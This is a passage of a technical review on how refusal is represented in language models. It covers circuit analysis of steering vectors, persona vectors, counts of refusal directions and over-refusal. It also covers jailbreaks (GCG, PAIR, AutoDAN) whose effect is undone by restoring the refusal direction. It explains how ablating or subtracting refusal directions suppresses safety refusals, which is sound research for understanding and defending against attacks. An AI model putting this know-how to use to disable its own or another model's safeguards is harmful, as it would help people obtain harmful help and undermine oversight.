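The result of copying an activation from one run into another can depend on which run supplies it. Suppose a model refuses whenever either of two components detects harm. If a harmless activation is copied into one of them during a harmful run, the model still refuses because the other component triggers refusal. But copying a harmful activation into either one during a harmless run causes refusal. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore distinguish activations necessary to maintain a behavior from those sufficient to restore it. They add that some models have backup components that take over when a researcher disables the usual ones.

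Researchers can also patch a single connection, so that only one later component receives the altered signal. A circuit is a set of connections that together produce a behavior. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes how researchers typically find one. They start at the model's output, test the connections that lead into it, keep the important ones, and repeat one step further back.

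They then check whether the circuit is enough on its own. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, call a circuit faithful if the model keeps its behavior when every connection outside the circuit carries activations from the other run. If m measures the behavior, M is the whole model and ∅ is an empty circuit, the faithfulness of circuit C is

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

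A value of 0.85 means 85% of the effect survives. Hanna and colleagues warn that two circuits may share many components and still do different jobs. In GPT-2, a small language model, they compared a circuit for naming a capital's country with one for naming an object's category. The two circuits shared 58% of their combined components. The category circuit reproduced 61% of the country behavior, but the country circuit reproduced only 20% of the category behavior.

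### Three refusal vectors in one circuit

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) uses these methods to compare a difference in means with two trained vectors in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. One vector was trained by next-token prediction to make the desired replies more probable. The other was trained by preference optimization on pairs of replies, to make the desired one more probable relative to the undesired one. Both trained vectors are universal and act at the same layer as the difference in means.

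The three vectors were about equally effective. Subtracting them produced success rates of 80% to 84% on JailbreakBench for Gemma and 81% to 85% for Llama, compared with 2% or less without steering. Adding them made the models refuse at least 97% of harmless prompts.

But the cosines between pairs of vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, so the most similar pair shares 18% of its squared length and the least similar pair 1%. The vectors are still clearly related, because even the lowest cosine is far above the chance level of about 0.02 at these models' widths. Some of the difference between them may be irrelevant to refusal, because the training didn't penalize length.

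To trace the vectors, Cheng and colleagues ran the same prompt with and without steering. They looked for positions in the reply where the steered and unsteered models gave different next tokens the highest score. At each of these positions, they measured the gap between the model's scores for the two tokens and estimated how much each connection contributed to it.

Testing each connection separately would take too long, so they used an approximation from Hanna and colleagues. Let u and u* be the sending component's output with and without steering, and let ḡ be the gradient of the score gap with respect to the receiving component's input, averaged over steering strengths from zero to full. The estimated effect of the connection is

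$$(\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{u}^{*})^{\mathsf{T}}\,\bar{\mathbf{g}}.$$

A connection scores highly if steering changes its signal a lot in a direction that matters for the next token.

Recovering 85% of the effect of the difference in means took only about a tenth of the connections. These circuits contained 900 of 8,790 connections in Gemma and 13,500 of 124,441 in Llama. In Qwen 3 8B, where the researchers studied only this vector, the circuit contained 16,100 of 195,865. The connections outside the circuit recovered almost none of the effect.

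The trained vectors needed largely the same circuits, which were similar in size. When Cheng and colleagues compared a smaller circuit for one vector with a larger circuit for another, about 90% or more of the smaller circuit's connections also appeared in the larger one. They then steered with one vector but let its effect pass only through another vector's circuit. Most of the effect remained in every combination, whereas random circuits twice the size recovered less than 10%. This swap is better evidence of a shared pathway than the overlap because it tests what the circuits do.

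### How unlike vectors can share a pathway

The low cosines between vectors are compatible with a single readout direction, because the parts of a vector that later layers don't read have no effect. Two otherwise unrelated vectors would have a cosine of 0.42 with each other if each had a cosine of 0.65 with the readout, and 0.10 if each had a cosine of 0.32 with it. The less aligned vectors could be just as effective if they were long enough.

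Another experiment supports this explanation. Cheng and colleagues set entries of the steering vectors to zero, starting with those where the average gradient of the score gap was lowest. The vectors kept most of their effect with about 85% of their entries zeroed in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama. The remaining entries of the three vectors overlapped significantly more than chance would predict.

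The average gradient at the steering layer estimates the readout direction. Because this gradient determined which entries were kept, the overlap suggests that the later layers are most sensitive to many of the same coordinates whichever vector the researchers apply. This is more direct evidence for a shared readout than the cosines between the vectors, though an overlap above chance still allows for considerable differences.

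In the most extreme case, nine of the 3,072 entries in Llama's difference in means were enough to suppress refusal. The success rate on StrongREJECT fell only from 87.2% to 82.7%. But the nine-entry vector barely induced refusal. Llama still answered 95.5% of harmless prompts when the researchers added it, compared with 3% when they added the full vector. Suppressing refusal may take a smaller push than inducing it, or the two effects may depend on partly different coordinates.

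The researchers also examined how steering passes through attention heads. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) explains that a head has two parts. The QK circuit computes attention scores, which determine how much information the head takes from each token, and the OV circuit determines what information the head copies into the residual stream. Between the attention layers, MLP blocks process each token separately.

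Cheng and colleagues steered with the difference in means while blocking its effect on one of these parts at a time. The table gives the success rates on JailbreakBench. The average loss, in percentage points, also includes any loss of the ability to induce refusal on harmless prompts.

| Steering with the difference in means | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
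| Nothing blocked | 80% | 85% | 83% | none |
| Attention scores frozen | 74% | 70% | 70% | 8.83 |
| Copied information frozen | 6% | 25% | 33% | 64.00 |
| Direct effect on copied information removed | 20% | 47% | 37% | 47.00 |
| Direct effect on MLPs removed | 57% | 9% | 50% | 45.17 |

Steering therefore works mostly by changing what the attention heads copy, not where they attend. The test covered only the difference-in-means vector, but the trained vectors' circuits fit the same pattern. At most 11% of their strongest connections led to the parts of a head that compute attention scores.

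Adding the same vector at every token may partly explain the small effect on attention scores. A score depends on the product of a query from the current token and a key from the token it might attend to. If we ignore normalization and token positions, the vector shifts every key equally, which changes all the scores for a given query by the same amount. This change cancels out because attention weights depend only on the differences between scores. In that case, the vector can redirect attention only by changing the queries.

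A per-prompt perturbation that varies by token doesn't have this limitation. It could shift the model's attention away from the harmful part of a request, as Arditi and colleagues' optimized string did. The results for universal vectors may therefore not apply to the strongest optimized attacks.

Even vectors that use the same connections can send different signals along them. For each head h, Cheng and colleagues calculated the signal that comes directly from the steering vector:

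$$\mathbf{z}_h = (\mathbf{s}\odot\boldsymbol{\gamma})\,\mathbf{W}_{OV}^{h}.$$

Here γ rescales each coordinate before it enters the head, ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry, and the matrix describes what the head copies. The researchers then checked which words each signal made more probable. One head in Gemma promoted words similar to "forbidden" for all three vectors. Another promoted harm-related words for the difference in means and the preference-trained vector, but those words were not among its top 100 for the vector trained by next-token prediction. Optimization changed some of what the heads contribute, though the overall pathway was largely the same.

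### How far the circuit evidence reaches

The 90% overlap sounds more decisive than it is, because Cheng and colleagues divide by the size of the smaller circuit:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|C_1\cap C_2|}{\min(|C_1|,|C_2|)}.$$

Suppose a circuit of 300 connections shares 270 of them with a circuit of 1,200. The overlap is 90% of the smaller circuit, but only 22% of all the connections in the two circuits belong to both. If both circuits had 900 connections, a 90% overlap would mean that 82% belong to both. An overlap of 90% is still far above chance, since even the largest circuits in the Gemma comparison contained only about 14% of the connections. The swap experiment doesn't depend on this overlap formula.

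A more serious gap is the lack of a control with an unrelated steering vector. Random circuits are a weak comparison because most connections matter little for any behavior. In Gemma, between 31% and 38% of the 100 strongest connections for each vector lead directly to the model's output, which any vector that turns refusals into answers has to change. Hanna and colleagues found that a large circuit can partly reproduce tasks it was not built for. If a circuit for steering the model's tone also transmitted the effect of a refusal vector, the shared connections would reveal little about refusal.

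The training data may also have made the vectors more alike. Cheng and colleagues obtained compliant replies to harmful requests by steering the model with the difference in means, so the vectors were trained partly to reproduce its effect. Wollschläger and colleagues' learned directions have the same problem. Training on replies from another source would be a stricter test.

The study also covers only one layer per model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), which trained vectors to improve mathematical reasoning, found that vectors at different layers performed similarly but appeared to rely on different mechanisms. The same could be true of refusal vectors. Cheng and colleagues also didn't require their trained vectors to be representationally independent of the difference in means. Repeating the swap with Wollschläger and colleagues' independent directions would better test whether optimization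 can find a separate pathway.

About half of the strongest connections in Cheng and colleagues' study led to MLPs, but they did not examine what the MLPs compute. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) studied the MLPs' role in refusal without steering. Copying MLP outputs from runs on harmful prompts into runs on harmless ones generally strengthened the refusal signal at the end of the model, and copying them the other way weakened it. The paper concludes that MLPs, especially those in later layers, write much of the evidence for refusal into the residual stream.

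The normal pathway also seems to have several parts that feed into each other. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) swapped the output of harm-detecting attention heads between harmful and neutral prompts. In five of six models, the contribution of later refusal heads changed accordingly. Swapping in one direction explained 19.5% to 34.6% of the difference between the two kinds of prompt, and swapping in the other explained 39.4% to 70.6%. Much of the signal must therefore reach the refusal heads by other routes.

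Patching one head at a time can miss a pathway of this kind. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), patching each of the most influential heads reversed only 3 of 49 mistaken refusals of harmless requests, and no head reversed any of 10 refusals of harmful ones. The paper interprets this as evidence that refusal is spread over many components. But those components could still contribute to a single decision, and counting reversed refusals misses contributions too small to reverse one alone.

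### Persona vectors and refusal

Changing a model's persona, the character it adopts in conversation, can also suppress refusal. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, studied this in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They computed a "compliant persona" vector as the difference in mean activations between prompts that tell the model to answer fully and prompts that tell it to be evasive or refuse. These prompts make the vector partly about refusal, more so than a vector for a trait such as kindness would be.

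At the layer where Zhong and Li added the persona vector, its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. These values are about 12 and 17 times the typical chance cosine, but the component along the refusal direction makes up only 3% and 8% of the vector's squared length. They conclude that the vector can't work by directly cancelling the refusal signal. The cosines alone don't establish this, and Zhong and Li would have had to remove that component and test the rest of the vector, as Li and colleagues did with other traits.

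Zhong and Li tested the persona vector on 313 harmful requests. They then tried to restore refusal, either by ablating the persona direction or by adding the refusal direction at earlier or later layers. The table shows how often the models refused.

| Intervention | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona vector added | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona vector, refusal direction added earlier | 2.6% | 23.0% |
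| Persona vector, refusal direction added later | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Persona vector, refusal direction added at two later layers | 65.5% | 70.0% |
| Persona vector, persona direction ablated at the same layer | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Persona vector, persona direction ablated slightly later | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Persona vector, random direction ablated slightly later | 1.6% | 32.3% |

The almost complete recovery in Llama, to 96.8%, looks like the strongest result, but it reveals little about how the persona vector works. The ablation happens immediately after the addition, at the same layer, and therefore undoes it. If P is the projection that removes the persona direction v, then

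$$\mathbf{P}(\mathbf{h}+\alpha\mathbf{v})=\mathbf{P}\mathbf{h},$$

because Pv is zero. Later layers receive exactly what they would have received if the researchers had ablated the persona direction in an unsteered model. The result does show that Llama can refuse normally without any component along this direction at that layer.

The slightly later ablation is more informative because a few layers have already processed the persona vector by then. Refusal still recovered to 85.9% in Llama, so most of the vector's effect must come from layers after that point. When Zhong and Li ablated the vector even later, refusal recovered only to 49.8%. Ablating a random direction had no effect, so recovery at this stage depends on which direction is removed.

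The experiments that add the refusal direction are harder to interpret. Zhong and Li argue that the model computes the refusal signal normally but the persona vector prevents later layers from expressing it. Their evidence is that adding the refusal direction helps only at later layers. But adding it early in Llama produced strange outputs. A safety classifier labeled 98.1% of them unsafe, while another judge found almost no harmful information in them (an average of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 3). Zhong and Li acknowledge that adding the direction early may cause a separate failure.

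Fewer refusals also didn't always mean more compliance. With the persona vector alone, 42.2% of Llama's replies counted as harmful, and 56.2% were neither refusals nor harmful, usually because they were incoherent or off-topic. But all the steered replies to 50 harmless prompts were coherent, so the vector had not damaged the model in general.

On balance, these tests suggest that the persona vector acts earlier on the same pathway as the refusal direction, rather than on a separate pathway. The persona vector is added before the layers where adding the refusal direction restores refusals, and the two vectors have opposite effects on refusal. If the persona vector bypassed the refusal decision altogether, strengthening the refusal signal afterwards would be less likely to restore refusals. But the two signals could remain separate for several layers and combine only shortly before the output.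 Measuring how much the persona vector reduces the refusal component at each later layer would help locate where they combine, and comparing the two vectors' circuits would show how much of the pathway they share.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) also attributes the change in compliance to a change in persona. It studied a vector that strengthens whichever persona is active. When a prompt assigned the model an evil persona, adding the vector raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 95%. With the same amount added under the usual assistant persona, compliance reached only 45%. A vector that acted directly on refusal would not obviously depend so much on the persona.

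The relation between persona and refusal also varies with the model and with how researchers extract the persona vector. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) computed a persona vector from role-play jailbreaks. In the residual stream of the transformers it tested, this vector pointed partly toward refusal, the opposite of what Zhong and Li found. In models with other designs, it pointed away from refusal. On one of these, Falcon-Mamba, the jailbreaks had a success rate of 79.5% after ablating only the persona direction, 38.0% after strengthening only the refusal direction, and 17.5% after doing both. The persona direction evidently had some effect that strengthening refusal did not fully counteract, but both directions could still affect the same final decision.

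## How refusal directions vary with the kind of request

Most experiments so far treat refusal as one behavior and compare harmful requests with harmless ones. But chat models also decline requests because they lack an ability or some information, and sometimes decline harmless requests by mistake. If each kind of refusal has its own direction, a difference in means computed from harmful prompts will miss directions that an optimizer could find. Researchers disagree about how many refusal directions there are, partly because they count different things.

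### Three meanings of "low-dimensional"

Researchers who call refusal low-dimensional may mean any of three counts. The variance count is the number of principal components that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors. Principal components are orthogonal directions, ordered by how much the vectors vary along each. The steering count is the number of distinct behaviors that adding vectors can produce. The ablation count is the number of directions researchers have to remove before the model stops refusing. All three differ from the dimension of a refusal cone, which is a region where every direction controls refusal by itself.

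A small example shows how the three can differ. Suppose activations have three coordinates and all harmless prompts are at (0, 0, 0). Half of the harmful prompts are at (10, 2, 0) and the other half are at (10, 0, 2). The model refuses if any coordinate is more than 0.5 away from zero, and the largest coordinate determines whether it gives harm, the law or missing information as its reason.

With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a single component along (10, 1, 1) accounts for 96% of the variance, so the variance count is one. This component is also the difference in means. Ablating it moves the harmful prompts to (0, 1, −1) and (0, −1, 1), and the model still refuses them all. The model stops refusing only after a second direction, (0, 1, −1), is ablated too, so the ablation count is two. Adding a vector along each coordinate to a harmless prompt produces three different refusals,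 so the steering count is three, or one if all refusals count as the same.

The variance count misses the second direction because it measures how far activations spread, and later layers may respond strongly to a small difference. The count also depends on which vectors are included. Some researchers use activations on individual prompts, while others use a handful of refusal directions, one for each kind of request.

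### Directions for eleven kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of requests. Each direction is the difference in means between 32 requests from the set and 32 ordinary ones. Seven sets concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. In the other four, the request is incomplete, has no definite answer, needs an ability the model lacks, or treats the model as a person. They used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and an older 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

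In Gemma, the cosines between refusal directions for different categories of request range from −0.06 to 0.92 and are typically 0.4 to 0.6. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because directions computed from separate samples of the same category have cosines above 0.95. Subject matter doesn't obviously explain them either, since each category covers many subjects. The safety and content-policy directions form one cluster, and the other four form another.

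A cosine of 0.5 is weak evidence of a shared refusal component here, even though it is far above the chance level for random vectors. Ten of the 11 directions use the same pool of ordinary prompts as a baseline. If the average activations for two categories and for the ordinary prompts are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions meet at 60 degrees, a cosine of 0.5. The two categories could then have nothing in common except that both differ from ordinary prompts. The cosines of 0.8 to 0.9 between several safety categories are better evidence of a common component.

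If all 11 directions have the same length, the reported cosines also imply that the single direction that fits them best accounts for about 61% of their total squared length. The remaining 39% or so lies in other directions.

The table shows results for Gemma. The second column compares each direction with the one for general safety requests. The third column gives the most common reason for refusing when the researchers added the direction, and the share of replies that contained it. The last column shows how many refusals remained after they ablated a single safety direction.

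| Kind of request | Cosine with general safety direction | Main reason when steered | Refusals left after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 1.00 | Safety (100%) | 11% |
| Help with crimes | 0.73 | Safety (88%) | 0% |
| Hate speech | 0.70 | Safety (72%) | 0% |
| Other safety concerns | 0.66 | Safety (56%) | 15% |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.65 | Safety (100%) | 0% |
| Unsafe requests with harmless lookalikes | 0.63 | Safety (60%) | 4% |
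| Professional advice | 0.51 | Safety (100%) | 6% |
| No definite answer | 0.31 | Lack of ability (92%) | 45% |
| Unsupported ability | 0.30 | Lack of ability (100%) | 45% |
| Model treated as a person | 0.23 | Lack of ability (100%) | 45% |
| Incomplete | 0.13 | Unclear request (76%) | 34% |

### Steering along the directions

To compare the directions, Joad and colleagues chose 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts so that the unmodified model refused half of each set. When they steered Gemma strongly along any of the directions, it refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones. Llama and Qwen responded similarly to most directions, although the one for incomplete requests had little effect on Qwen. Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions act as a single control knob for refusal.

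Strong steering almost guarantees this conclusion, because a model that refuses everything gets the same score whichever direction caused the refusals. In an appendix, Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the directions are easier to tell apart at moderate strength. At one such strength, Gemma refused between 38% and 82% of harmless prompts, depending on the direction.

Some of that range may arise only because certain directions need to be applied more strongly. A fairer comparison uses strengths at which the model refuses a similar share of harmless prompts. Six directions each had a tested strength at which the model refused 65% to 71% of harmless prompts, and at those strengths it refused 95% to 100% of harmful ones. The trade-off does look nearly the same for these six, but refusals of harmful prompts were so close to the maximum that moderate differences wouldn't show.

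A single readout direction would produce this pattern. The directions differ more clearly in the reasons the models give for refusing. Adding the "unsupported ability" direction made Gemma answer a question about theft by saying it was a text-based AI without a body. The effect was weaker on the other models. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person led Qwen to cite safety in 64% of replies.

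*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes a similar shift. Adding a direction for knowledge-based refusals led a model to cite a lack of information, while adding one for safety-based refusals led it to cite safety. The example is a single matched pair of prompts, so it doesn't show how common the effect is.

Joad and colleagues also tested whether the reason a model gives for refusing depends on the subject of the prompts. They rewrote their safety prompts as requests on the same subjects that the model is unable to fulfill, then computed a new direction. With this direction added, Gemma cited a lack of ability in 26 of 50 refusals, up from 6. Three other rewritings shifted the reasons as intended by only 4 to 7 replies, and two didn't shift them as intended. The comparison is with the unsteered model rather than the model steered with the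 original direction, so the rewriting may not account for the whole change.

In Gemma, then, steering reveals about one direction for whether the model refuses and about three for the reason it gives. The differences in reason don't help an optimizer that targets a compliant reply, so the ablation results are more relevant to what it could find.

### What remains after ablation

Joad and colleagues ablated the safety direction in Gemma, then tested the model on 47 requests of each kind that the unmodified model had refused. Refusals on safety grounds nearly disappeared. Between 34% and 45% of the other refusals remained, which they attribute to components that the safety direction doesn't capture.

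But ablation stopped more than half of those other refusals, including about two thirds of the refusals of incomplete requests, whose direction has a cosine of only 0.13 with the general safety direction. The different refusals therefore have more in common than the cosines indicate.

Some of the remaining replies may also express inability rather than refusal. A text model asked to transcribe a recording can't comply, whatever happens to its refusal direction. The automatic classifier tends to count such replies as refusals. When Joad and colleagues checked it against three human annotators on another set of prompts, the annotators disagreed on some replies, including requests for clarification and statements of inability.

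Joad and colleagues also ablated each category's direction in turn and measured its effect on refusals of all kinds. In Gemma, no category's direction stopped more than 15% of them, and they conclude that individual directions transfer poorly. This test is harder to interpret, however, because the general safety direction failed even on the kind of request it came from, stopping only 2.5% of safety and content-policy refusals. The choice of prompts within a category evidently mattered a great deal, since another direction, computed from a different selection of prompts in the same dataset, stopped 96% of those refusals and 25% of the others.

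The study's main text also reports that a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 81% of refusals in Gemma, 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen. However, its detailed results give averages of 46%, 38% and 35% for that mixture, and the higher figures match the results for directions computed from other selections of prompts. The mixture's results are therefore weaker evidence for a common refusal component than the main text suggests.

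### A shared core of features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for the source of the common effect. For each category, they scored every feature j by how much more often it was active on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones:

$$\Delta_j = f_j(\text{refused}) - f_j(\text{answered}),$$

where f is the share of prompts on which the feature is active. Averaging the directions of the ten highest-scoring features produced a vector that increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, much like the original directions. Vectors made from random features had a much weaker effect.

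They then listed the top 1,000 of 16,384 features for each category. At one of the Gemma layers they examined, 893 features appeared on all 11 lists, and only about 1,170 appeared on any list. They interpret the common features as a reusable core of refusal and the rest as a tail tied to particular subjects or styles, such as harassment or requests for unsupported media. On this account, the direction for category c has two parts:

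$$\mathbf{r}_c = \mathbf{s} + \mathbf{u}_c.$$

Adding a category's refusal direction induces refusal mainly through the shared part s, while the category's own part u influences the reason for refusing. This would explain why directions with moderate cosine similarity to each other affect refusal rates so similarly.

The overlap between the lists may be less meaningful than it looks. Most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive at any given token. If fewer than 1,000 features distinguish the two groups of prompts, the rest of each list must be features that score zero, and software that breaks ties in a fixed order would put the same ones on every list. The number of shared features was almost the same at all three layers (878, 893 and 882), which is consistent with this explanation. Comparing the lists of ten features used for steering would be a stricter test.

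The features' meanings are also uncertain. One feature was labeled as being about harmful public messages in one dataset and unsupported media in another. Joad and colleagues take this as a sign that features depend on context. But a language model wrote each label from the 20 prompts in a dataset that activated the feature most, so the labels would probably reflect the dataset even if the features did not depend on context.

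### Refusals of harmless requests

Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* studied harmless tasks that involve alarming text, such as translating a violent sentence or classifying its sentiment. It computed separate directions for each task, both for over-refusals and for correct refusals of harmful requests. The table shows how much of each set the best single direction captures.

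| Model | Correct refusals | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

A single direction describes over-refusals less well in all three models, but the gap is large only in Llama. In Llama, it also took more principal components to explain 80% of the variance in activations on over-refused prompts.

The paper's explanation is that middle-layer activations group mainly by task. Over-refused requests lie inside the group for their task, close to requests the model answers, so the step from an answered request to a refused one is short and points in a different direction for each task. Short steps are also more sensitive to sampling noise, which can make directions look more varied than they are. Some of these tasks produced fewer than 20 over-refusals, so noise may account for part of the higher variance count.

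Estimates of the similarity between the over-refusal and ordinary refusal directions vary widely. In the paper's comparison across models, the cosine between them was 0.67 in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma 3. In a similar comparison, Joad and colleagues found a cosine of only about 0.1 in Gemma 2. The models and prompts differ, and the range is too wide for either result to be a safe guide to other models.

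Ablation shows more overlap between correct refusals and over-refusals than the low cosines suggest. Removing the ordinary refusal direction from Llama reduced correct refusals from 65% to 20% (a 69% relative drop) and over-refusals from 55% to 25% (a 55% relative drop). A method that steers differently for each task eliminated all the over-refusals, but correct refusals still fell to 30%. The paper concludes that over-refusal requires task-specific interventions. The results support this insofar as the task-specific method was more precise, but even that method didn't separate the two kinds of refusal cleanly.

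### The same request as text, image or audio

Researchers can also vary the form of the input while keeping the reason for refusal the same. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that accepts text, images, audio and video. They turned 520 harmful text requests into synthetic speech, video and pictures of the words. They also made mixed versions that split the request between text and another input.

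The refusal directions for image, audio and video had cosine similarities of 0.94, 0.97 and 0.90 with the text direction. For inputs that mixed more than one form, the similarities were 0.73 to 0.86, and the directions were only 45% to 72% as long as the text direction. The model refused about 97% of requests in a single form but fewer than 80% of mixed ones on average. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the weakening to the shorter length rather than the change in direction, so mixed inputs seem to weaken the usual refusal signal rather than replace it.

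Wang and colleagues applied principal component analysis to seven of these directions, and the first component explained about 80% of the variance. The analysis normally subtracts the average of the vectors first, so this figure describes how the vectors differ from one another, not how much of the total one common refusal direction accounts for. The researchers interpret the first component as strength, because it separates the long single-input vectors from the short mixed ones, and the second as the type of input. They conclude that the directions lie in a two-dimensional subspace.

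The common direction is nevertheless strong. The reported cosines and lengths imply that the text direction alone accounts for at least 80% of the seven vectors' total squared length, without subtracting the average. At the lowest steering strength, adding the text direction raised refusals of mixed harmful inputs from 78.9% to 91.9%, almost as much as a direction extracted from all the input types, which raised them to 92.4%. Wang and colleagues did not test how many directions they would have to remove to stop refusal, so the 80% figure describes only the vectors' geometry, for one model and one set of requests.

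### How many directions safety refusals need

Considerable evidence suggests that a single direction controls refusals made on safety grounds. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found that ablating one direction was enough to suppress refusals of harmful queries, whether or not the model was instructed to refuse on safety grounds. Several extraction methods, including clustering and principal component analysis, produced directions that worked. In general contexts, however, even a five-dimensional subspace did not reliably control refusal.

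This fits Joad and colleagues' finding that ablating a safety direction removes nearly all safety refusals but leaves many others. Ablating one direction can therefore be enough for safety refusals, even if removing refusals in general takes more.

Winninger found higher counts in some newer models, using a fast way of estimating a refusal subspace. The method trains a nonlinear classifier f to tell activations on harmful prompts from those on harmless ones, and then averages the outer products of its gradients:

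$$\mathbf{M} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(\mathbf{h}_i)\,\nabla f(\mathbf{h}_i)^{\mathsf{T}}.$$

The classifier is most sensitive to changes along the leading eigenvectors of M. The model may use different directions to decide whether to refuse, so Winninger tested the eigenvectors by removing those directions from the model.

Removing one direction made Qwen 2.5 7B and the two smallest Qwen3 models answer at least half of the harmful requests. Qwen3 8B answered 20% with one direction removed, 62% with three and 73% with five. The 14-billion-parameter model answered only 19% with five removed. Winninger suggests that larger models represent complex behaviors in more dimensions.

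Model size can't be the whole explanation, because Arditi and colleagues reduced refusal with a single direction in older models of up to 72 billion parameters. The number of directions also depends on how researchers search for them. On Qwen3 8B, removing five refusal-cone directions had less than half the effect of removing Winninger's five. Refusal in the largest model may need more than five directions, or the method may have found the wrong ones. That model's general-knowledge score also dropped after ablation, and Winninger could not explain why.

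Of the five directions added to Qwen3 8B, only the leading one clearly induced refusal of harmless requests. Another induced some refusals but soon made the model produce nonsense, and the other three had little or no effect. The count for this model is therefore about one when directions are added and at least three when they are removed, although Winninger doesn't rule out a mistake in the implementation. Removing the later directions was also much less effective when the leading one was left in place.

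The number of refusal directions a study finds may also depend on how varied its prompts are. Winninger's dataset contains harmful and harmless requests in four languages. Linear classifiers could tell harmful requests from harmless ones with over 95% accuracy on a narrower, mostly English dataset, but they did much worse on the multilingual one. A study that uses only similar English prompts could find that one direction is sufficient, even if the model needs several to cover a wider range of requests.

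## Experiments that restore the refusal direction or train against its removal

Researchers can use two kinds of experiment to study which refusal directions an optimized attack uses, since counting the directions doesn't show this. In one, they let an attack succeed, restore the refusal direction and check whether the model refuses again. It should if the attack works only by suppressing that direction. In the other, they train a model to keep refusing under either optimized perturbations or removal of the refusal direction, then test it under the one it wasn't trained on. If optimized perturbations amount to removing the refusal direction, training against either should protect against the other.

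### Restoring the direction after an attack

*Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) reports both kinds of experiment on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. It begins with four attacks that change only the text of a request. GCG searches for a string to append, PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request until it works, AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and the fourth attack uses a fixed set of templates written by people.

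For each attack A, they took the HarmBench requests on which it succeeded and averaged how far it had moved the activation at the last token of the request:

$$\mathbf{s}_A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\mathbf{h}(A(x_i)) - \mathbf{h}(x_i)\big).$$

These shifts pointed away from refusal at all but the earliest layers. Their cosine similarity was much higher with the reversed refusal direction than with a control direction computed from randomly divided prompts. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) later found the same pattern with six attacks, which weakened the refusal direction by up to 83%.

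The alignment could be a by-product of success, since any attack that makes a model comply will probably leave its activations looking more like those of prompts it answers. Yu and colleagues therefore ran the successful attacks again and reset the component along the refusal direction to its usual value:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,(\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{h}) + m\,\hat{\mathbf{r}},$$

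where m is the average component on the same harmful requests without the attack. They report that this effectively disabled all four attacks. The models had not simply broken down, because their scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell by less than one point.

Restoring the component only returns it to its normal level for harmful requests, so it is a better test than adding a refusal vector, which can make a model refuse almost anything. If an attack left this component alone and disabled refusal somewhere else, restoring it should make little difference. Suppressing the direction therefore seems necessary for these attacks to work.

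A component whose restoration brings back refusal may not be the only one the attack changed. Suppose a model adds the outputs of two harm detectors and refuses when the sum exceeds 1.5. Both detectors normally output 1, and an attack lowers each to 0.6, for a sum of 1.2. Restoring only the first detector raises the sum to 1.6, so the model refuses again, although the attack weakened both detectors equally.

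The layer also matters, because in late layers the component along the refusal direction may reflect a decision already made in earlier layers. An attack could then change that decision without acting on the refusal direction, and restoring the component would still reverse the outcome.

These experiments also involve only text-based attacks. A perturbation optimized in the hidden states can produce activations that no prompt would, so it might not need to suppress the refusal direction. Restoring the refusal direction under such perturbations would test this directly.

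### Vectors from one jailbreak that counter others

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) looked for a mechanism shared by different jailbreaks, without choosing the refusal direction in advance. They collected 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each effective type, they computed a "jailbreak vector", which is the average difference between a model's activations on the same requests with and without the jailbreak.

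They then subtracted each vector while the model processed successful jailbreaks of the vector's own type and of other types. Across four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the average success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 14%, depending on the vector and the model. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left it at 57% to 71%. GCG appends unreadable strings that differ from prompt to prompt, yet its vector stopped every jailbreak in the test on the three models for which they computed it.

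Adding the vectors had the opposite effect. On harmful requests without any jailbreak, it produced success rates of 27% to 93%, compared with 0% to 19% for the random vector.

Most cosines between the vectors were 0.4 to 0.6, which is weak evidence of a shared mechanism because all the vectors were computed by subtracting the same baseline. One vector's success against other jailbreaks is better evidence, but it needs a control on harmless requests, because a vector whose subtraction made a model refuse everything would also counter every jailbreak.

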